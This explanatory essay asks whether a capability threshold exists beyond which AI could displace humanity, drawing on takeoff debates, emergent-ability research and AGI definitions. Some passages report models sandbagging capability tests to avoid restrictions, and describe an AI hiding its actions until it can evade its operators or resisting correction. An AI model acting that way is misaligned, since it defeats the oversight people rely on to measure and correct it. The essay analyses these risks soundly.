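# Is there a capability threshold beyond which AI could displace humanity, and how could it be defined?

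## What does it mean to ask for a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the right response to that risk, changes. AI companies set such thresholds in their safety policies, and governments set them in law. The gravest risk under discussion is displacement, in which humans permanently lose the power to decide their own future, whether or not they survive. Many researchers think an AI system could cause this if it were capable enough. They disagree about how capable it would have to be, and some doubt that any level of ability marks a real change.

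### Displacement and its two routes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment, a condition very close to displacement, as the loss of both humanity's meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. The second requirement excludes many cases, such as a city that lets software run its traffic lights. The city has delegated a decision, but people still have the power to decide as long as they can overrule or replace the software.

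Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, which is compatible with survival and even prosperity. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so an argument that humanity would go extinct has to show why adaptation and recovery would fail everywhere. An argument that humanity would be displaced does not need to show this, so displacement may require much less capability than extinction. Anyone who proposes a threshold therefore has to say which outcome it applies to.

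In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that AI might cause. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans. Under incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example by getting food and shelter or forming social ties. Under disenfranchisement, humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Displacement is permanent disenfranchisement. Bales notes that it would also raise the risk of extinction, because people who care whether humanity continues now make many of those decisions. A dictator using AI to conquer the world would be a disaster but not displacement, because a human would still be making the decisions.

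Whether displacement would be a catastrophe is debatable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith treats the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as a catastrophe, but grants that a critic could question this. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing it.

AI could displace humanity by two main routes. In a takeover, AI systems seize control against human wishes. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the second route needs no coordinated grab for power, and that it could leave humans unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. Two other publications draw similar distinctions. *Dimensional Characterization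 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) models sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. The two routes could have quite different capability thresholds, because a takeover depends on what AI can do against opposition, while gradual disempowerment depends on whether AI does people's work well enough that institutions stop needing people.

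### What capability leaves out

A system's capability is what it can do if it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. A locksmith can open a neighbour's front door, but most locksmiths never do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the two terms in nearly these words and offers tests for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the need for power. It scores each propensity from −3 to +3 and marks, for each test item, the range within which a system behaves well, so a system can be too cautious for one task and too reckless for another. More capability, by contrast, generally means success on more tasks, so it is more natural to set a threshold for capability than for propensity.

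Propensity is hard to separate from capability in practice. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), tests of propensity often conflate the two when the test situations vary in difficulty. For example, if a system fails to steal a password in a simulated office, it may be disinclined to steal or just bad at it.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: an AI system must have sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity to cause harm. They divide the environment into the importance of the processes the system affects, the channels through which it can act (such as an internet connection), and its permissions, such as authority to move money or run code. A system that can create new cloud computing resources has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both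 use the same model.

Power, by contrast, is what the system ends up with. Bales follows Carlsmith in using the word for whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of goals, such as money. One side can gain power in this sense without the other losing any. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that a leading mathematical theorem about power-seeking similarly defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and that a machine could seek such power out of a selfless wish to benefit humanity. Showing that AI will become powerful is therefore only part of showing that humans will be displaced. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting those is speculative.

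The best reason to define the threshold by capability is that capability limits what a system can do, whatever its propensities and access. Propensities and access are less reliable limits, because an operator can widen a system's permissions in an afternoon and a new round of training can shift its propensities. But we can know what a system is able to do and still know little about how dangerous it is. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest considering the gap between AI's consequential capabilities and the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt it. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so they don't derive a universal safety threshold from this gap.

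### How developers make current models

Bengio and colleagues describe how developers build today's general-purpose models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds a huge amount of text and other data to a neural network, a program made of layers of adjustable connections. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the training program adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, in response to each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters judge some outputs, while in mathematics and programming an automatic check can establish whether an answer is right. Developers also train models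 to write out intermediate steps, so that using more computing power when the model is run produces better answers. Finally, they add software that lets the model plan, use tools and act over many steps towards a goal, which makes it an agent. Developers don't program a model's abilities by hand, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. Those abilities can grow at every stage, including after release when someone supplies better tools, so a measurement can go out of date even if the underlying model hasn't changed.

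### From Turing to the present dispute

The idea that machines will at some point be capable enough to take over is as old as the study of machine intelligence. Alan Turing (1951) presented it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. He thought that once machines could learn from experience, they would soon outstrip human powers. He concluded that "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control" (reprinted in Information Age, 2025). This prediction implies a capability threshold, but Turing did not say where it was.

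His wartime colleague I. J. Good placed the threshold at the "ultraintelligent machine". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines this as a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected it to design still better ones. It would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, but later says it is uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative and mentions that the human race might become redundant. Good also guessed that a machine of ordinary human intellect, if anyone could build one, would need only twice the money to become ultraintelligent, which suggests that machines would not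 stay at human level for long.

The modern term is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The words "nearly all" make this a slightly lower bar than Good's. Both definitions compare the machine with individual people, and some sceptics object to that comparison. The Information Age article, written by an AI researcher, argues that human groups are already superintelligent. No single person knows how to build a nuclear power station, but people together do, and competition between groups limits the power of this collective intelligence. A machine that outperformed every individual might still have to contend with people acting together. The same article reports the opposite view from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in December 2024 put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent.

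The dispute has since widened from how high the threshold is to whether there is one. Bengio and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what combination or level of capabilities a loss of control would require. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense comes in degrees and at several levels, and people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when history would lead one to expect conflict, mobilisation and reversals.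 If he is right, the outcome at a given level of capability depends heavily on how people respond, possibly before AI reaches that level.

### Three kinds of threshold

Some of this disagreement comes from using the word "threshold" for three different things. A threshold can be a point where the risk really does jump. For example, a lump of uranium can sustain a chain reaction only above a certain mass, which physicists discovered and could not have changed by agreement.

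A threshold can also be a vague zone with clear cases on either side, like dusk between noon and midnight. Chin and colleagues' account of control fits this picture best, with displacement at the far end of a long scale.

A threshold can also be a line that somebody sets for policy. An authority sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour because drivers and police need the same number, even though nothing happens to a car at exactly that speed. Bengio and colleagues use "risk threshold" in this sense, for a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers specific actions when a system exceeds it.

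Even if a critic proves that the risk rises smoothly with capability, with no sudden jump, we can still set a threshold, just as we set speed limits although the danger of driving rises smoothly with speed. A company that announces such a threshold hasn't shown that the risk jumps there. The choice of threshold also has to be justified, because it can be far too low or too high, as a speed limit of 5 or 500 would be.

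### Four tests and a drink-driving limit

The yardstick applied here to proposed thresholds consists of four questions. It is not a standard from the literature.

1. Is there a reason why the risk, or the right response, changes at this level and not at some other?
2. Is crossing the line necessary for the danger, or sufficient for it?
3. Can anyone measure the capability before a system crosses the line?
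4. Does the measurement hold up when someone has a motive to cheat?

A principled threshold passes all four. The fourth question is unusual for AI because the model being tested may itself cheat. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment, a behavior called sandbagging. Developers also have a motive to cheat, since a model just under the threshold is cheaper to release than one just over it.

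The legal blood alcohol limit for drivers illustrates these questions. It is 0.08 per cent in most American states and 0.05 in Utah and many European countries. The limit partly satisfies the first question. Alcohol slows reactions and clouds judgement, and the risk of a crash rises slowly at first and then steeply, so there is good reason to set a limit somewhere around these levels. But there is no reason to choose 0.08 over 0.07, as the variation among sensible countries suggests.

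The drink-driving limit fails on the second question. Drivers over the limit are more likely to crash, but most get home safely, and some sober drivers crash too.

A drink-driving limit is useful because the police can check it with a one-minute breath test before anyone gets hurt. The reading usually comes after the driver has crossed the limit, but this matters little because the police can then take away the car keys. With AI, the delay could matter a great deal if a system past the threshold could already hide that fact or resist correction.

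The limit is also fairly hard to game. The device measures alcohol, which causes the impairment, so a driver cannot lower the reading by acting sober. Most tests of AI capability measure performance, which is closer to asking the driver to walk in a straight line. Unlike a drunk driver, though, a dangerous AI might do badly on purpose.

The blood-alcohol limit is therefore not a principled threshold, but it is still a good law. Legislators could set it roughly and correct it later because they could learn from thousands of crashes each year, and no single crash prevented them from changing the limit. Displacement is permanent by definition, so if an AI threshold were set too high and displacement occurred, it would be too late to correct it. The case for an AI threshold therefore has to rest more heavily on the first two questions, the reason for the line and how well it fits the danger,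 than the case for a traffic law does.

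## Why would the risk jump at some level instead of rising smoothly?

The best reason for a capability threshold would be that one exists in nature, like the critical mass of uranium. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, think AI will probably cross at least one such threshold. They argue this in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by comparing AI with nuclear reactions and with the evolution of the human brain.

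### How a small change starts a runaway reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus gives off more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Suppose each fission causes k further fissions on average. With k at 0.5, a single fission leads to half a fission in the next generation, a quarter in the one after, and so on. For any k below 1, the total, counting the first fission, is

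1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

So the total is 2 when k = 0.5, 10 when k = 0.9 and 100 when k = 0.99. At k = 1, every generation is as large as the last, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each generation is larger than the last. When k = 1.1, a single fission leads to nearly 14,000 fissions in the hundredth generation alone, and the reaction keeps growing until the fuel blows apart or something absorbs the neutrons.

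Each fission works the same way at k = 1.01 as at k = 0.99. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that adding a little uranium, which moves k smoothly past 1, is still enough to change the outcome completely. They therefore take little comfort from steady trends in AI, such as the roughly exponential growth, tracked by the research organisation METR, in the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

A sharp threshold can still be predictable. The US Department of Energy handbook section *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication* gives an example in which a source emitting 1,000 neutrons a second produces a level of 2,500 a second in a reactor at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986. Operators can use this rise to locate the critical point before they reach it. In the department's *Subcritical Multiplication* example, they withdraw the control rods in steps, and the count climbs from 50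 a second to 500 as the rods move 12 inches. Meanwhile, the inverse of the count falls towards zero, and extending its curve to zero puts the critical point at about 13 inches. Operators know from the physics what to plot, but nobody has identified an equivalent of k for AI, so nobody can draw a similar graph.

A reaction can also cross the threshold and still grow slowly. Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor at k = 1.0006, where a reaction doubles in about 1,155 generations. At k = 1.02, it doubles in 35. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some unforeseen effect might have raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could drop in the emergency cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Fermi was safe because he stayed very close to the threshold and knew the relevant physics well enough.

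The comparison also requires a feedback loop. Fission has a k because each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions. The obvious counterpart is AI doing the research that produces better AI. An ability that doesn't feed back into itself, such as translating French, has no k, so the nuclear case gives no reason to expect a jump in risk from it.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no capability threshold on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) has any particular significance. AGI here means AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They also argue that comparing AGI with nuclear weapons reliably leads people to wrong predictions and bad policies. But that comparison is mostly about what happens when a powerful new device arrives. Whether AI development contains a loop with a k that could pass 1 is a separate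 question, which we can only answer by looking at AI development.

### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Intelligence has arguably crossed a threshold once already. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts, such as a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. The wiring differs somewhat and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans have no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains got bigger and better in small steps, yet humans have travelled to the moon, which is far beyond chimpanzees' use of sticks to fish for termites.

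Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows which change made the difference, or whether AI is close to a similar point. Size alone can't make the difference for AI. By their figures, OpenAI's language models grew a thousandfold within four years, from 1.5 billion adjustable weights in GPT-2 to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That is far more than the fourfold difference between the two brains, but it didn't put GPT-4 in a position to take over.

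In the best-known reply, *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI before anybody builds the powerful one, and that the slightly worse version will already transform the world. Chimpanzees seem to be a counterexample, since they are slightly worse versions of humans and have not transformed the world. Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving offspring, not for making technology or doing science, and that an individual gains little by passing knowledge to the next generation. A few simple changes might have made chimpanzees far better at technology, but evolution was not selecting for that. AI developers do look for such changes because they want useful products at every stage, so AI's usefulness should grow much more steadily.

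Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one. He expected the world economy to double within four years at some point before it first doubled within one. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes more than 23 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that the human case is more striking because evolution did not select for technology. Natural selection produced brains for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans, and those brains turned out to be general enough to build a nuclear power plant. Relatively few genes separate humans from chimpanzees. So a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can make a huge range of new tasks possible at once, and AI developers could stumble on a similar change.

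Yudkowsky also disputed that a system almost as capable as another must have almost as much effect. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. His most relevant example for a takeover is concealment. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing would have a reason to wait, because it would expect its operators to catch it. A slight improvement that made it certain of hiding everything could change its behaviour completely, because it could then act. This doesn't depend on any jump in intelligence, but it does assume that the AI already wants something its operators would forbid.

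Both men were arguing from a single case of evolution, and neither could say how much difference a given improvement in AI would make. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, split Christiano's reply into two claims. He gave a probability of about 50 per cent to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30 per cent to the claim that humans will pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI. Researchers have missed big ideas before, as when the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave the details of a network to an automatic training process, which may reward whatever is easy to measure instead of what they want. Developers could then overlook something important for much the same reasons as evolution did. Ngo concluded that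 Christiano's reply was plausible but far from fully convincing.

The history of other technologies supports Christiano's view, though less clearly than it may seem. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it delivers at once. AI Impacts considers large jumps extremely rare across technologies and has seen no convincing argument that AI is different, though it calls the question open. Progress is bumpier on a finer scale. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) examines 1.74 million records of electronic components, a field in which firms have always competed on usefulness. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, it identifies years in which the best products improved by more than about 26 per cent. In 78 per cent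 of cases, the burst of progress lasted a single year. Adding data on competition and the mix of products did not help forecast the next burst. So steady selection for usefulness is compatible with progress in unpredictable steps, but a step of 26 per cent is far smaller than the gap between a chimpanzee and a human.

### Culture as an explanation of the gap

Comparing one human brain with one chimpanzee brain may be a mistake. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate the planet because they accumulate culture over generations, more than because they are individually clever. European explorers, with the same brains as everyone else, starved in places where local people lived well on inherited knowledge. No individual invented the moon rocket, and a human raised without culture would not get far towards building one.

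On this view there may still have been a threshold, but it lay in how well people learned from one another. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on copying. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through 10 people on average before it is lost, counting the first. At 95 per cent it passes through 20. This is the formula 1/(1 − k) again, with the chance of a correct copy in place of k. If each person with the skill passes it on to more than one other on average, it can spread through the whole population, just as a reaction can keep growing when k exceeds 1. A small improvement in memory or imitation could therefore have greatly increased what humans achieved together.

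But AI may not have this particular jump ahead of it. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that evolution is an odd training method. Each brain starts from scratch, learns for a lifetime and then dies, and evolution adjusts the genes only slightly before the next attempt, so progress was bound to leap once one generation could build on what the last had learned. A language model, by contrast, learns from humanity's accumulated writing from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI for this reason.

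The cultural explanation weakens the argument from brain size more than the argument from shared knowledge. Software can be copied exactly, so AI systems might pass on what they learn with almost no loss, which no human culture has managed. This would produce a new leap only if they discovered enough worth passing on. The human case shows that power can leap without a leap in design, but we can't use it to predict where AI would make such a leap. If culture caused the human leap, testing AI systems one at a time could miss a similar one.

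### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers have looked for smaller jumps in language models, where they can run experiments. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper compares models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10²³ FLOP, five times as much. Another test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 failed it, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, a much larger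 model of the same general type, later passed.

These findings alarmed people concerned with safety, because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps came mainly from how answers were scored. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and has the same independent chance p of getting each digit right. If only a perfect answer counts, its expected score is p⁵.

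| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

As the number of errors falls steadily, the chance of a perfect answer rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the improvement was smooth. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring. In image-processing networks, they created a sudden "ability" by choosing a suitable cut-off. They did not claim that real jumps were impossible.

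Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement, but doubted that it explained everything. Later work partly supports them. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) points to tests, such as French–English translation, that showed jumps even with partial credit. It also questions partial credit itself, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Among the newer studies it reviews, Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and found sharp transitions in how much the models memorised, even on a continuous measure of error, while Sun and Wang compared thousands of models on twelve standard tests and found no sharp transition on any of them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*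 (2024) describes a mathematical kind of threshold, in which a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve a retrieval task of a given difficulty.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* how both sides could be right. They trained hundreds of small models at each size, identical except for the random numbers that set their starting weights and the order of their data. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. Around the critical size, the models split into a group that had learned to do this and a group that hadn't, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth climb, depending on luck. Every model below a minimum size, such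 as three layers, failed, and most models needed to be well above that minimum to succeed. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error, and it reappeared when they retrained parts of two commercial language models 80 times each. They did not train large models repeatedly from scratch because it would cost too much.

By 2026 the debate had moved from whether jumps exist to which ones are real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the choice of score or a mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, and that some reflect real transitions. But a real transition in adding long numbers would not establish a threshold for displacement. The level at which each ability appears depends on the model family, the data and chance, so many separate jumps could add up to a fairly smooth rise in overall capability. They would produce a single large jump only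 if they happened together, or if one missing ability had been holding back the others. Yudkowsky and Soares think long-term memory could be such an ability.

All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate. If a plan has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. An attempt to take control from humans might have this structure, and the risk would then rise steeply even if reliability improved smoothly. Real plans leave some room to correct mistakes, and an AI that could correct them would not need such high reliability. But the example shows that a system can improve smoothly on a finely graded test while what it can accomplish changes suddenly. The finely graded test is still useful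 because people can use it to see improvement while the success rate is close to zero.

### Suddenness and warning time

Yudkowsky and Soares say that thresholds matter little to their main conclusion, that superintelligence would kill everyone. That conclusion requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans, whether this takes days or decades. Gradual disempowerment depends even less on a jump, because it happens step by step.

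A sharp threshold matters because it gives people less time to react. Yudkowsky and Soares compare waiting until AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon. Hominids took millions of years to get halfway and two days to finish the trip. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they add that nobody could have seen the threshold by inspecting primate brains, and that AI could cross one inside a laboratory without any accident to alarm the public.

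Smooth growth can leave little time as well. Bacteria that double every hour take a day or two to form a visible colony in a dish, then cover the dish within hours. Christiano's picture gives people more warning, because weaker AI systems would disrupt the economy before stronger ones could take over. Yudkowsky doubted in the 2021 exchange that people would use the warning well. He noted that Covid spread in fairly predictable waves and governments still did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

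Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that the speed of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome. But a slower takeoff could change the outcome if people used the extra time to make AI safer or to stop building it, and Jedlička's point that societies under threat tend to mobilise gives some reason to think they might. For policy, the practical difference between a sudden and a gradual rise is how far below the danger the threshold must lie. That margin has to cover all the progress AI could make between one test and the next, and during the time it takes to respond. If capability could jump, past progress is a poor guide to how large the margin should be.

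## Is human-level general intelligence the threshold?

AGI is the usual candidate for the level at which AI becomes dangerous. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) notes that some people use AGI to identify the point at which extreme risks begin. AGI can serve this purpose only if people agree on what it is. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions ranging from AI about as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a human to AI that is better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

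### Intelligence as a formula

The most general definition leaves humans out altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions and gives it a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. They score an agent π by adding up, over all environments μ,

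2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent's score is a weighted sum of the total reward V it can expect in each environment that a computer could simulate, with V on a scale from 0 to 1. Simpler environments count more. An environment's complexity K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

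The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. On an intelligence test, the right answer for the number that follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

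IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless elsewhere. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. That ranking seems right for a measure of generality, but the measure doesn't provide a threshold. No point on the scale corresponds to human level, and no program can compute K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) concede that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward.

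The weighting also makes the score a poor guide to whether an AI could displace humanity. A world of eight billion people who want to stay in charge is an extremely complex environment, so success in it adds almost nothing to the score. Two agents could have nearly the same universal intelligence even if only one could outmanoeuvre a government.

### Comparing AI with people

Most later definitions measure AI against people. Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, classify systems as narrow or general and assign them to one of six levels of performance. Level 0 covers systems with no AI, such as a calculator. "Emerging" AI does as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. The higher levels compare AI with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" AI matches at least the median, "expert" AI the 90th percentile and "exceptional" AI the 99th, while "superhuman" AI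 outperforms everyone. To be placed at a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. Physical tasks don't count, and the system doesn't have to be in use.

Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 as emerging AGI. They think "competent AGI" best matches most earlier definitions and could bring rapid social change. In their 2025 update, they still rated AI as only emerging, according to Todd in *Do we already have AGI?*. But the grid has no agreed set of tasks, so ratings depend on judgement, and a system that is competent at "most" tasks could still be hopeless at many others. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels of generality instead, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes.

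*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its test for AGI adapts the tests psychologists use on people, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

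| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, which is tested with questions such as "what was her name?" about somebody the user introduced the day before. The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used figures from the original table. So there is no official score for the much stronger models that companies have released since.

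Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90 per cent with zero for long-term memory and still be seriously impaired by amnesia. Adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. Multiplying the ten scores would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero, because it scores zero on at least one ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes scoring systems by how coherent their abilities are.

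Google DeepMind's more recent plan, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), assesses ten faculties separately instead of combining them into a total score. They include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would answer the same private test questions. Each system's profile would show what share of people it outperforms on each faculty. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, because good tests are still lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

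Legg now uses a three-step scale, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything humans can, including exceptional feats such as composing symphonies or developing new scientific theories, and superintelligence lies beyond that. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* describes minimal AGI as the point where AI stops failing in ways that would surprise us in a person. This suggests testing a system by letting people search for ordinary tasks it gets wrong. On 25 November 2026, Digg reported that Legg had raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65 per cent. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, complains in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that Legg moved the goalposts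 with a similar wording, which required AI to beat only typical human performance.

Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, sets the bar near the top of human ability. He would train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. An advantage of this test is that the model can't look up the answer, provided the developer keeps all later physics out of the training data. But passing would be evidence of scientific genius, which very few humans have. Failure would be harder to interpret, because today's models learn from far more text than survives from before 1911, and a model might fail for lack of training data. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

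The same system could count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) uses "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and notes that no human is intelligent in this way. A warning that AGI is dangerous could therefore refer to something like an ordinary office worker or all the world's best experts combined.

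### Why abilities arrive unevenly

In mathematics, AI managed exceptional tasks before ordinary ones, the reverse of the order that Legg's scale suggests. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, according to QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it was too easy to tell the best models apart. Yet two months later, Legg still considered minimal AGI to be in the future.

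This unevenness is called jaggedness, and *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) credits AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the phrase "jagged intelligence". It also exists on a small scale. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A high average score is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at a particular task.

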